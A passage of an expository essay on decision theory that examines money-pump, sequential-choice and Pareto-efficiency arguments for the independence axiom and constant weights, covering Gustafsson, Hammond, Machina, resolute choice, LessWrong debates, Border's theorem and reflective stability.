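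Samuelson's point about tea and milk doesn't answer this, because it supports only the view that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on what would have happened in other states, which Buchak can accept. Separability is a claim about how to combine the values of outcomes into a value for the whole gamble, and it doesn't follow from the fact that only one state is actual. It may still be a requirement of rationality, but showing that takes an argument that goes beyond Pareto efficiency over world-states.

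One awkward feature of Buchak's agent might provide such an argument. Before the toss it prefers $Y/Z$ to $X/Z$, but if the coin lands heads and it can still switch, it will want $X$ instead of $Y$. Gustafsson uses choices made in stages like this to defend independence.

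## Deriving independence from sequences of choices

An argument about a single choice can't show that $X$ is better under heads, because the agent chooses before the toss. Suppose the agent can choose again after the coin lands. After heads, the agent faces a plain choice between $X$ and $Y$. If it chooses as it would have with no coin involved, it takes $X$. This choice shows the preference "given heads" that Demski had to assume.

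An agent is *forward-looking* if its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. Arguments from sequences of choices assume that agents are forward-looking instead of assuming that preferences are separable.

### Trading back after heads

The risk-weighted agent that squares probabilities values $X$ (1 for certain) at 1 and $Y$ (1.5 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing) at 0.96. But if tails yields $Z$ (1.5 for certain), the agent values $X/Z$ at 1.125 and $Y/Z$ at 1.215.

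1. The agent holds $X/Z$. A trader offers to exchange it for $Y/Z$ at no charge, and the agent accepts.
2. The coin lands heads, so the agent now holds $Y$, which it values at 0.96.
3. The trader offers $X$ in return for $Y$ and a fee of 0.01. The agent would have 0.99 for certain, so it accepts.

If the agent had refused both trades, it would have had 1 under heads. It has 0.99 instead. Under tails it gets 1.5 either way. The agent has therefore ended up with a dominated result, and we can see this by comparing final outcomes one state at a time. Buchak's agent accepts that kind of dominance, so this argument has a hold on it that the single-choice argument lacked. (If the trader also charged 0.01 for the first exchange, the agent would accept that too and lose under tails as well.)

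*Money pumping* (Armstrong, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of loss. In a *strong* money pump, the agent returns to what it held at the start, minus the fees, so the trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. In a *weak* one, the agent ends up where it would have been without trading, minus the fees, but a lottery has been drawn along the way, so the trader needs a new lottery to do it again. Violations of transitivity allow strong money pumps, while violations of independence allow only weak ones.

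Armstrong also argues that agents who satisfy independence are safe. If such an agent prefers its new gamble to its old one, the new gamble must be better under heads or better under tails. If the coin lands that way, the agent won't trade back for free, so the trader can't be sure of returning it to where it started.

### An agent that sees the swap coming

The agent in this example was *naive*. It chose the best plan, which was to get $Y/Z$ and keep it, without asking whether it would carry the plan out. Suppose instead that it knows every offer in advance and works backwards from the last choice, a method called *backward induction*. It sees that after heads it would pay 0.01 to get $X$ back. Accepting the first trade therefore leads to 0.99 under heads and 1.5 under tails, which it values at 1.1175. It values keeping $X/Z$ at 1.125, so it refuses the trade and loses nothing.

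This agent is also vulnerable to a different series of offers, which *Money-Pump Arguments* uses against violations of independence. The agent starts with $Y/Z$. Before the toss, it can pay 0.05 to prevent any later offer of a swap. If it doesn't pay and the coin lands heads, someone will offer it $X$ for $Y$ at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so not paying amounts to having $X/Z$, worth 1.125. Paying leaves it with $Y/Z$ less 0.05, worth 1.165, so it pays, even though it could have kept $Y/Z$ for free by turning down the swap.

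An agent that simply keeps to its plan avoids both losses. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice* and defended it in a 1990 book. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Here are the results for all three versions:

| State | Probability | No trades, keeps $X/Z$ | Naive | Resolute, keeps $Y/Z$ | Foresighted, pays to block the swap |
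|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, gamble wins | 0.4 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Heads, gamble loses | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| Agent's valuation | | 1.125 | 1.1175 | 1.215 | 1.165 |

Keeping $X/Z$ dominates what the naive agent gets, and keeping $Y/Z$ dominates what the foresighted agent gets. Nothing in the table dominates what the resolute agent gets.

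### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from general premises about choosing in stages, with no trader and no fees. He represents a decision problem as a tree. At some branching points the agent chooses, at others chance does, and each path ends in a consequence. A behaviour rule picks out one or more acceptable options at every point where the agent chooses. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the approach, and Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, presents a plain-language summary by an AI model, which Hammond endorsed. There are three main premises:

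- *Behaviour is consistent in subtrees.* At any point, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem. This is the requirement to be forward-looking.
- *The shape of the tree doesn't matter.* If the same lotteries are achievable in two trees, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both.
- *The rule covers every finite decision tree.* The agent may never meet most of them.

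To see how independence follows, suppose the rule accepts only $X$ in a simple choice between $X$ and $Y$, and compare two larger trees. In the coin-first tree, the coin is tossed, and the agent then chooses between $X$ and $Y$ if it lands heads and receives $Z$ if it lands tails. In the choice-first tree, the agent chooses between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$ before the coin lands.

1. After heads in the coin-first tree, only the simple choice between $X$ and $Y$ remains. By consistency in subtrees, the rule accepts only $X$.
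2. Acceptable behaviour in the coin-first tree therefore always leads to $X/Z$.
3. The agent can achieve $X/Z$ or $Y/Z$ in either tree.
4. Since the shape of the tree doesn't matter, acceptable behaviour in the choice-first tree must also lead to $X/Z$. So the rule rejects $Y/Z$ there.

If the rule accepts both $X$ and $Y$ in the simple choice, the same steps show that it must accept both $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$.

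A forward-looking risk-weighted agent gets $X/Z$ in the coin-first tree and $Y/Z$ in the choice-first tree, so its result depends on the shape of the tree. A resolute one gets $Y/Z$ in both trees, but only by taking $Y$ after heads, which violates consistency in subtrees.

Every branch of a chance point must have a positive probability. If heads had zero probability, $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$ would be the same lottery. Hammond notes that without this restriction, no consequence would count as worse than any other.

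None of these premises refers to dominance, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent that violates independence loses anything. Hammond objects that such an agent may revise its plans even though nothing unforeseen has happened. He also objects to the usual practice of reducing a multi-stage problem to a single choice of plan, because people can change their minds later in real decisions.

Continuity doesn't follow from the three premises. Suppose there are three outcomes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an agent always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of $c$. If those chances are equal, it prefers the one with the higher chance of $a$. Using a fair coin to mix each of two lotteries with the same lottery $Z$ halves the differences in these chances but doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Its preferences therefore satisfy independence, but no single utility function represents them.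 To get expected utility, Hammond adds the premise that a small change in the odds can't abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, starts from preferences between pairs of options instead of from behaviour. "Regrettable" refers to avoidable mistakes, not bad luck. Savage's example was a man who adds a radio to his order for a \$2,134.56 car because another \$93.85 seems trifling, although he would never spend \$93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond calls preferences *prerational* if some behaviour rule, covering every finite decision tree, would always avoid results that are regrettable according to those preferences. Such a rule must exist, but the agent doesn't have to follow it. The agent may also make a new plan at every point, because only its next move counts.

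Preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. The strict form excludes states that make no difference to the agent's preferences. With continuity and some further conditions, every state gets a positive probability, whereas the complete class theorem can allow weights of zero.

This version no longer assumes that agents keep to their plans. But whether a choice is regrettable still depends only on what the agent can achieve from that point on. The resolute agent's choice of $Y$ after heads is therefore a mistake by definition, and someone who thinks that choice is reasonable has no new reason to change their mind.

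### How much each version of independence needs

Gustafsson's arguments do aim to show a loss. They also separate versions of independence that are easy to confuse:

| Version | Requirement | Extra premises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, it doesn't prefer $Y/Z$ to $X/Z$ | None |
| Strong | If the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, it prefers $X/Z$ to $Y/Z$ | Completeness, transitivity and a form of stochastic dominance |
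| Two-way | The agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ exactly when it likes $X/Z$ at least as much as $Y/Z$ | The same, and that adding a cost to an option makes it worse |

All three arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* share some further premises. The agent is forward-looking and uses backward induction. If it prefers one option to another, it would still prefer that option after paying some small amount for it. Finally, rational preferences never lead an agent that knows what offers are coming to pay for something it could have kept for free.

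The argument for the weak version relies only on the offer to block a later swap. It works without completeness or transitivity, because each step uses only a preference the agent is known to have. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs the strong version, as Gustafsson's theory with good, neutral and cancelling outcomes showed.

The strong version must also rule out two other kinds of agent. One prefers $X$ to $Y$ but has no preference either way between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$, without being indifferent. Completeness excludes this agent directly, which is where the argument uses that axiom. The other is indifferent between $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$, and it takes a few steps to turn its preferences into something a trader can exploit:

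1. Make $X$ slightly worse, and call the result $X^-$. If the change is small enough, the agent still prefers $X^-$ to $Y$.
2. The agent prefers $X/Z$ to $X^-/Z$, because the second differs only by a loss under heads.
3. It is indifferent between $Y/Z$ and $X/Z$, so by transitivity it prefers $Y/Z$ to $X^-/Z$.
4. It now prefers $X^-$ to $Y$ but $Y/Z$ to $X^-/Z$, which violates the weak version.

The agent will then pay a trader who offers to block a swap of $Y$ for $X^-$. So the argument for the version of independence that expected utility theory requires is only as strong as the argument for completeness.

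Allais preferences don't necessarily violate the weak or the strong version, because they are preferences between whole gambles and the agent may be indifferent between the parts that differ. Gustafsson therefore gives a separate argument that uses a pair of choices. Gamble 1 guarantees \$1 million, and Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Gamble 3 offers an 11% chance of \$1 million, and Gamble 4 offers a 10% chance of \$5 million.

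A fair coin decides which choice the agent gets. If it lands heads, the agent can have Gamble 2 for free or Gamble 1 for a small fee. If it lands tails, the agent can have Gamble 3 for free or Gamble 4 for the same fee. The prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the fee lowers utility by 0.005. The risk-weighted agent pays after heads, because it values Gamble 1 minus the fee at 0.995 and Gamble 2 at 0.9901. It also pays after tails, because it values Gamble 4 minus the fee at 0.015 and Gamble 3 at 0.0121.

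Before the toss, the plan of always paying gives a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of \$1 million and a 5% chance of \$5 million, less the fee. The plan of never paying gives the same chances with no fee, so the agent prefers it. But once the coin has landed, the agent prefers to pay, whichever way it landed. Gustafsson concludes that Allais preferences force the agent to act against a preference of its own.

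The two plans give the same chances but distribute the prizes differently over the states. The agent that pays therefore does better in some states, so this is not yet a failure of Pareto efficiency over world-states. The book adds an earlier choice that produces such a failure. Suppose the agent starts with Gamble 2 on heads and Gamble 3 on tails, and can pay 0.003 before the toss to prevent the later offers. It foresees that it would otherwise pay 0.005 for the same overall chances, so it pays 0.003. It then has exactly the gambles it started with, less 0.003 in every state.

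The argument assumes that an agent prefers to pay less for the same chances, but Buchak already accepts a stronger premise. It doesn't need completeness or transitivity. A similar argument applies to Ellsberg's urn. A defender of either set of preferences can resist these arguments only by questioning backward induction or denying that a rational agent must be forward-looking.

### Whether past risks still count

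The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility has no reason to treat a risk as irrelevant just because it is over. With 1.5 under tails, the risk-weighted agent wants $Y$ under heads. It can still want $Y$ after the coin lands heads, because it did run the risk of getting tails. It then doesn't want to swap, so the trader can't make money from it.

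His example was a mother with one treat for two children, much like the parent who prefers to toss a coin between Ann and Ben. Suppose Ann wins the toss. A parent who ignored the result would face the original choice again, and would prefer to toss again after every toss. A sensible parent gives Ann the gift, and so seems to take account of the fact that Ben could have won.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers as Broome does, by counting fairness as part of the outcome, which gives a forward-looking parent a good reason not to toss again. That seems right about the parent, but it doesn't settle Machina's general claim, because Buchak's agent doesn't count risk as part of the outcome.

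The book also considers how a resolute agent could bring itself to take $Y$ after heads, and objects to each account:

- The agent takes $Y$ while preferring $X$. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice. The plan was a good way to get what the agent wanted before the toss, but the agent now wants something else.
- The agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. But if it has to give up its original preferences to avoid a loss, that is evidence against them.
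- The agent makes itself unable to depart from the plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. This is an additional option, which the original problem didn't include. If we add it, we can also attach a cost to it that makes it unattractive.
- The agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not paying for what it could have had for free. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is no reason in itself to stick to it, and that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

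(Another account has the agent keep to its plan only when it doesn't prefer to abandon it. That is no help here, because after heads a forward-looking agent does prefer $X$.)

The objection to choosing against your own preference is strong if the agent prefers $X$ after heads, but Machina's agent doesn't. It keeps its original preferences and acts on them. Anyone who says that it "really" prefers $X$ is assuming that only the remaining possibilities count, which is the point in dispute.

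Pareto efficiency doesn't decide the matter either. No available plan dominates keeping $Y/Z$ before the toss, and $X$ still doesn't dominate $Y$ after heads. More generally, an agent never ends up with a dominated plan if it ranks whole plans in a way that respects dominance over outcomes, chooses the best plan from a finite tree, and carries it out. This holds whether or not its preferences satisfy independence. Independence therefore follows from Pareto efficiency only for forward-looking agents.

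However, keeping to a plan has the odd result that an agent's choice can depend on a prize they can no longer get. Suppose two resolute agents have the same attitude to risk and have both just seen heads. Under tails, one would have received 1.2 and the other 1.5. Because of this difference, the first takes $X$ and the second takes $Y$. Many people will think this is a good enough reason to require agents to be forward-looking, but it is a separate reason from avoiding dominated choices.

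### The debate on LessWrong

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for dropping independence. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to derive from his other postulates for two thousand years before they found consistent geometries without it. The post accepts Hammond's theorem but argues that independence is only one way to avoid exploitation, since a resolute agent also avoids it.

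The post originally claimed that foresighted agents were safe too. Thornley replied that they are not safe on the usual definition, because they can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The agent that pays 0.05 to block a swap does this. The author agreed and added a correction, which leaves resolute choice as the post's main alternative.

The post's central example is less convincing. In ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Such an agent won't stake everything on a repeated gamble that raises its wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal chances. The average gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss leave the agent with $1.5\times0.6=0.9$ of what it had. If gains and losses are fixed sums, however, the agent judges a gamble by its average gain. The post claims that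 this agent is resolute and violates independence.

Several commenters doubted that. One argued that the agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its final wealth, and such an agent satisfies independence. The author replied that the two differ when gains and losses are fixed sums. For example, an agent with wealth of 100 might be offered equal chances of winning 60 or losing 50. The average result is a gain of 5, so an agent following the growth rule accepts, but the average logarithm of wealth falls, so an agent with logarithmic utility refuses.

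This reply creates a different problem, because the growth rule rejects a gamble that adds 60% or takes away 50%, even though it also leaves the agent with 160 or 50. The agent therefore has no single ranking of lotteries over its wealth after the gamble. This is a more basic departure from the axioms than violating independence, which presupposes such a ranking. Another commenter pointed out that the post needed a case where the agent keeps to its plan even though reconsidering partway through would change it. The risk-weighted agent after heads is such a case.

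Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objection that resolute agents must either act against their preferences or change them. The author answered, much as Machina might, that the agent's preferences are about the whole course of events and stay the same throughout.

The post draws support from a comment by Garrabrant, who thinks every argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once its observations rule them out. *Updateless* agents violate this assumption because they choose a whole policy and go on caring about those worlds. But as someone noted in reply, they can still choose between policies by expected utility. Giving up the forward-looking premise therefore allows an agent to violate independence but doesn't require it to.

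### Agents that care about more than money

Even if all agents were forward-looking, the argument might not apply to every goal they could have. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* points out that outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, while the decision trees in these arguments put the same outcome in several places. If an agent cares about how it reached an outcome, some of these trees are impossible, because an outcome such as "Ann gets the gift by a fair toss" can't appear on a branch where nobody tosses a coin.

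The essay suggests getting around this by assuming that one general rule connects beliefs and desires to choices, whatever an agent wants. We can then test a proposed rule on an agent that cares only about having more money, as philosophers do with Newcomb's problem. The decision trees are possible for this agent. If a rule leads it to an avoidable loss of money, the rule serves the agent's only aim badly, so we can reject the rule for everyone.

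If the tests show that this agent should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then it should maximise the expected value of some utility function over amounts of money. This result covers only lotteries over money. To extend it to other goals and to choices without known odds, the essay relies on an inference to the simplest explanation. It argues that the correct general rule must agree with expected utility in the simple case, and that expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that does.

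The essay presents this as a sketch, and a defender of resolute choice can still resist it. An agent that cares only about money has no concern for fairness or for keeping to plans, but it need not be forward-looking. If such an agent is risk-weighted, it can rank whole plans by its own formula, turn down the swap after heads, and avoid the loss that was meant to count against its rule.

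## Getting the same weights in every decision problem

An agent that maximises expected utility uses one set of weights for all its decisions. The complete class theorem supplies weights for one menu at a time, so an agent can pick an undominated option from every menu even if explaining its choices takes different weights each time. An argument from Pareto efficiency can rule this out only by comparing whole patterns of choice and showing that an agent with shifting weights does worse overall than it could have.

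### Two menus and a fair coin

An agent that follows the maximin rule judges each option by its worst world-state. In an example with two states, the first menu contains $(4,0)$, $(0,1)$ and all their mixtures, and the second contains $(1,0)$, $(0,4)$ and all their mixtures. From the first menu, the agent chooses $(4,0)$ with probability 0.2 and $(0,1)$ otherwise, which yields an expected 0.8 in both states. From the second, it chooses $(0,4)$ with probability 0.2 and $(1,0)$ otherwise, which also yields an expected 0.8 in both states.

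Each choice is admissible. The first is optimal only under weights of 0.2 on state 1 and 0.8 on state 2, because only those weights make $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally good. The second is optimal only under weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so no single pair of weights makes both choices optimal.

Now let a fair coin decide which menu the agent gets, and average the payoffs in each state over the coin:

| Rule | From menu 1 | From menu 2 | Average |
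|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Largest product | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Equal weights | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

The maximin agent averages 0.8 in each state when it could have averaged 2. An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs, as in Nash bargaining, takes the midpoint of each line. It does better than the maximin agent but still averages less than 2 in each state.

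This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let $q_m$ be the probability of menu $m$ and $v_{m,i}$ the payoff in state $i$ of the agent's choice from that menu. Apply the complete class theorem to the agent's whole plan instead of to a single choice. If no other plan has better averages, there are weights for which the plan maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_m q_m\,v_{m,i}=\sum_m q_m\Big[\sum_i w_i\,v_{m,i}\Big].$$

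The choice from menu $m$ appears only in the bracket for $m$, so the same weights $w_i$ make the agent's choice optimal on every menu with positive probability. Therefore, if no single set of weights fits all of an agent's choices, some other plan dominates the agent's plan on average.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. Suppose it picks menu 1 only 10% of the time. Taking $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ then averages $(0.4, 3.6)$, which is worse in state 1 than the maximin plan's $(0.8, 0.8)$. But the agent could take $(4,0)$ from menu 1, and from menu 2 take $(0,4)$ with probability $5/9$ and $(1,0)$ otherwise. This averages $(0.8, 2)$, which again dominates the maximin plan.

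### Leaving the coin out of the world-state

The improvement exists only in the averages. If we count the coin's result as part of the world-state, there are four states and the payoffs look like this:

| Plan | Menu 1, state 1 | Menu 1, state 2 | Menu 2, state 1 | Menu 2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal weights | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Neither plan dominates the other. No other plan dominates the maximin plan either, because a dominating plan would have to include an improvement within one of the two menus, and neither menu has one.

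This is awkward for Demski's programme because the sketched argument for independence includes coin flips in the world-state, while this argument for constant weights works only if we leave them out.

The complete class theorem still gives weights for the four-state table, which are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 for the maximin plan. If these weights were beliefs, the agent would think state 2 was 80% likely when the coin picks menu 1 and 20% likely when it picks menu 2, as though the coin were strong evidence about the state. An agent that thinks the coin has nothing to do with the state can't have those beliefs. This isn't a good objection to a maximin agent, which has no view about which state is likely, though it would be to an agent whose weights are supposed to be its beliefs.

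A better reason to average over the coin is that the agent already averages over the chance device that mixes its options. Its 0.8 in state 1 of menu 1, for example, is the average of a 20% chance of 4 and an 80% chance of nothing. It is hard to see why the agent should treat the coin, which picks its menu, any differently.

The timing differs, because the agent mixes after it has seen the menu and the coin lands before. If the maximin agent chose a plan for both menus in advance, its rule would select $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, since a worst case of 2 is better than a worst case of 0.8. But once the coin has landed on menu 1, the agent prefers $(0.8,0.8)$ to $(4,0)$ and will abandon the plan if it can. The ambiguity-averse trader who wants to cancel a limit order once the price is known has the same problem. The two-menu argument therefore applies to agents that choose menu by menu, but not to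 a resolute maximin agent, which makes its plan before the toss and keeps to it.

### Budgets that add up

Sometimes no coin is needed, because the agent faces both menus and the results add up. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for Arbital, describes a hospital administrator called Robert who has \$100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The options include:

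- \$1 million for a liver transplant, which will save one child
- \$100,000 for a dialysis machine, which will save three people
- \$10,000 to train nurses in hygiene, which will save an expected hundred

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, swapping them would save two more lives and leave \$900,000 to spend. Once no such swap remains, there is some price per life such that he has taken the options that cost less per life and refused the ones that cost more. Robert doesn't have to value money for its own sake or have a price in mind. He may think it taboo to put a price on a life, and just rearrange the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

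The price need not be unique. If Robert funds everything below \$500,000 a life and nothing above \$600,000, and no option falls in between, then \$510,000 and \$590,000 describe his choices equally well. Large options also spoil the result, according to the essay. A programme that would save 100,000 people for \$200 million costs \$2,000 a life, but Robert can't afford it. If he has \$4 million left, he may have to spend it on saving eight people and turn down a \$5 million option that would save fifteen. A finely divisible budget fills the gaps between options, as mixing does in the complete class theorem.

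Robert may also care more about some lives than others, in which case he no longer aims simply to save as many as possible. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children in one department, and gives up one child to save two old people in another. He trades four old people for each child in the first department, but only two in the second. If he reversed half of the first trade and all of the second, just as many children would live, and two more old people would too. Using different exchange rates in the two departments therefore wastes lives, whatever the right rate is.

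The essay makes the same point with fruit. Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have been better off not trading.

In these examples the age groups and the kinds of fruit take the place of world-states. The argument also works for world-states proper, as long as the payoffs add up in each one. Consider the farmer with two fields of the same unknown kind, who divides each field equally between apples and carrots:

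| Plan | Total if normal | Total if strange |
|---|---|---|
| Both crops in each field | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 |
| Apples in the first field, carrots in the second | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

The second plan is an ordinary Pareto improvement because it gives the farmer more apples in both world-states, with no averaging over a coin flip. This holds however much the farmer dislikes risk, and whether or not the tenth apple is worth as much as the first, as long as more apples are better. This is probably the best argument that Pareto efficiency requires constant weights.

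However, it covers only decisions that the agent can treat as one package. A maximin farmer who plans the two fields together will choose the second plan and do nothing wrong. Suppose this farmer also has an orchard that yields ten apples if the fields are normal and none if they are strange. To even things out, the farmer plants carrots in two thirds of the first field and all of the second, and gets $13\tfrac13$ apples in either state. Only weights of one third on normal and two thirds on strange support this plan. If the orchard yielded its ten apples in the strange case instead, the supporting weights would be reversed. The farmer trades apples between states at a single rate within each package, but the rate changes from one package to the next.

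### Weights that depend on which menus are likely

A result known on the forum LessWrong as the Fungibility Theorem raises the same issue for an agent with several values. Suppose the agent's policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy raises the expectation of one value without lowering that of another. If the agent can randomise, its policy then maximises the expectation of some weighted sum of the values. A policy covers every decision the agent might face, so the same weights apply to all of those decisions.

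Maximin and Nash bargaining are procedures that take any menu and return a choice, not policies in this sense. Participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether the theorem applies to procedures. One argument was that we should give the agent a prior over the menus it might meet. A procedure that keeps changing its weights is then dominated in expectation under that prior, as in the coin example. So Pareto efficiency requires constant weights once there is a prior over menus.

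The reply was that the agent can apply its procedure to the prior, picking one plan for all menus before it sees any of them. That plan is efficient. But the same procedure may pick a plan with different weights under a different prior, so no single weighted sum reproduces the procedure.

For example, suppose a biased coin chooses between the two menus, picking menu 1 60% of the time, and a maximin agent chooses its plan before the toss. Its best plan takes $(0,4)$ from menu 2, and from menu 1 takes $(4,0)$ with probability $11/15$ and $(0,1)$ otherwise. This plan averages 1.76 in each state, and only the weights 0.2 and 0.8 support it. If the coin picks menu 1 40% of the time, the best plan is the mirror image, and only the weights 0.8 and 0.2 support it. The agent never picks a dominated plan, but there are still no common weights that support both choices.

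We could repeat the argument by tossing a fair coin to decide which biased coin to use. Menu 1 then has an overall probability of 50%, and $(2,2)$ beats $(1.76,1.76)$. But the agent could plan for this coin as well, and choose $(2,2)$. The regress stops only when the agent has a prior over everything it might ever face and picks one plan for all of it, which makes its weights constant by construction. An observer still can't infer from these weights what the agent would have done with a different prior. If an agent has been choosing menu by menu and now wants to adopt constant weights, Pareto efficiency doesn't determine whether it should derive them from its present beliefs or its original ones.

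### Border's theorem

The economist Kim Border instead took probabilities as given and looked for utilities. In *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, Border (1992) showed that an agent's choices from menus of lotteries either fit expected utility or are dominated in advance under some prior over the menus. Part of the result's appeal was that it doesn't assume independence. In the lecture notes *Aspects of normative decision theory*, Border (1984) remarks that it isn't clear why anyone should want to obey the independence axiom.

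The notes prove a finite version with these assumptions:

- There are finitely many money prizes, and larger prizes are better.
- There are finitely many menus, each with finitely many lotteries.
- The agent picks exactly one lottery from each menu, and we take this to mean that it strictly prefers that lottery to everything else on the menu.

The agent's choices fit expected utility if a single utility function, increasing in money, gives every chosen lottery a higher expected utility than each of its rivals. If no such function exists, there is a probability distribution over the menus and an alternative plan that never picks the agent's choice from any menu. The alternative plan's overall lottery either stochastically dominates the agent's or is identical to it. Border states without proof that if the two are identical, an arbitrarily small change to the lotteries is enough to produce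 strict dominance.

The proof resembles the hyperplane argument. Each choice and each pair of neighbouring prizes gives a linear inequality that the utilities must satisfy. By Gordan's theorem, either some list of utilities satisfies all the inequalities strictly, or we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they cancel out when added. In the second case, rescaling these multipliers gives the probabilities of the menus and of the rejected lotteries.

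The risk-weighted agent that squares probabilities makes a good test. It takes $X$ (1 for certain) over $Y$ (1.5 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing). When a fair coin mixes each with $Z$ (1.5 for certain), it takes $Y/Z$ over $X/Z$. Suppose the agent gets the first menu with probability $1/3$ and the second with probability $2/3$:

| Plan | Chance of 1.5 | Chance of 1 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
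| Agent's choices: $X$, then $Y/Z$ | 60% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Rejected options: $Y$, then $X/Z$ | 60% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The agent strictly prefers its own choice on each menu, but the two plans give the same chances. If $Y$ on the first menu is improved so that it wins with probability 0.81, the agent values it at 0.984 and still takes $X$. The plan of rejected options now has a higher chance of 1.5 and a lower chance of nothing, so it stochastically dominates the agent's plan. Border treats the Allais preferences in the same way. As in Gustafsson's argument, a fair coin makes the overall chances equal, and shifting a little probability in Gamble 2 from nothing to \$1 million then makes the rejected gambles better.

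Almost any prior will do if the alternative plan may sometimes agree with the agent, so "under some prior" doesn't mean we have to choose the prior to suit the agent's mistakes. Suppose the two menus are equally likely. Someone who tosses a coin between $X$ and $Y$ on the first menu and takes $X/Z$ from the second gets the same overall chances as the risk-weighted agent, and better chances with the improved $Y$. In general, we can scale the multipliers down until they fit within any prior that gives the relevant menus positive probability.

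The dominance in Border's theorem is still weaker than Pareto efficiency over world-states would need. It compares the overall chances of each prize, averaged over the menus, and ignores which states produce the prizes. If we list the result of every chance device separately, the agent's plan does better than the plan that dominates it in some states and worse in others. Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, so this gap is no defense for the risk-weighted agent. Planning ahead is a defense, because an agent that ranks whole plans by the risk-weighted formula will never choose a stochastically dominated one. The theorem therefore counts only against risk-weighted agents that treat each menu as if it were the only one.

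Getting the same weights also requires menus that have something in common. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) builds on a similar condition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1975. A finite list of strict choices between pairs of lotteries fits expected utility exactly when no weighted average of the chosen lotteries equals the same weighted average of the rejected ones. Linear programming can check this quickly. Checking the usual axioms is less informative, because the two Allais choices alone don't violate independence.

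Lim and Strzalecki then prove that if an experiment draws its lotteries at random, with prizes from a continuous range, the choices fit expected utility with probability one, whatever the subjects choose. New prizes keep appearing, and their utilities can be set freely to explain the choices. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, no subject violated expected utility. When utility was also required to increase with money, 2,035 of the 4,741 subjects faced questions on which a violation was possible, and 414 committed one, taking the option each subject chose more often as their choice. One utility function can therefore easily fit many decisions when the decisions are about different things. Allais's gambles work as a test because they reuse the same three prizes.

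### Choosing a successor

The theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* also derives one standard for all menus, but without showing that anyone loses anything. It assumes two axioms.

The first axiom, *consequentialism*, is that the agent's choice depends only on the numbered list of lotteries in front of it. The choice may be random, and the rule need not be sensible. An agent that always takes the first option satisfies the axiom, and so does one that assigns numbers to outcomes and picks the lottery whose average is closest to 12.

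The second axiom, *reflective stability*, concerns a leader who is about to retire. The leader picks a successor, then a chance device picks a menu, and the successor chooses from it. The device's probabilities are known and don't depend on who the successor is. Suppose some candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader on every menu that might come up. The leader is reflectively stable if the successor it picks then leads to the same overall lottery as that candidate would. The motivation is that an organisation keeps its character only if its leaders appoint people who will act as they do.

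Independence follows quickly from stability and consequentialism. Suppose the leader takes $X$ when the menu is $X$ and $Y$. Now suppose a successor will face that menu if a coin lands heads, and will have only $Z$ if it lands tails. A candidate who chooses as the leader does produces the lottery $X/Z$, and a candidate who takes $Y$ produces $Y/Z$. Stability requires the leader to choose $X/Z$. By consequentialism, the leader must make the same choice whenever its options are $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$, including when they are plain lotteries and there are no successors.

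The argument needs both axioms. Stability links choices made before the coin lands to choices made afterwards, and consequentialism lets us treat a successor, a coin and a menu as a single lottery. These are close to Hammond's premises that behaviour is consistent in subtrees and that the shape of the tree doesn't matter. A resolute agent violates stability, because what it chooses after heads depends on what it would have received after tails.

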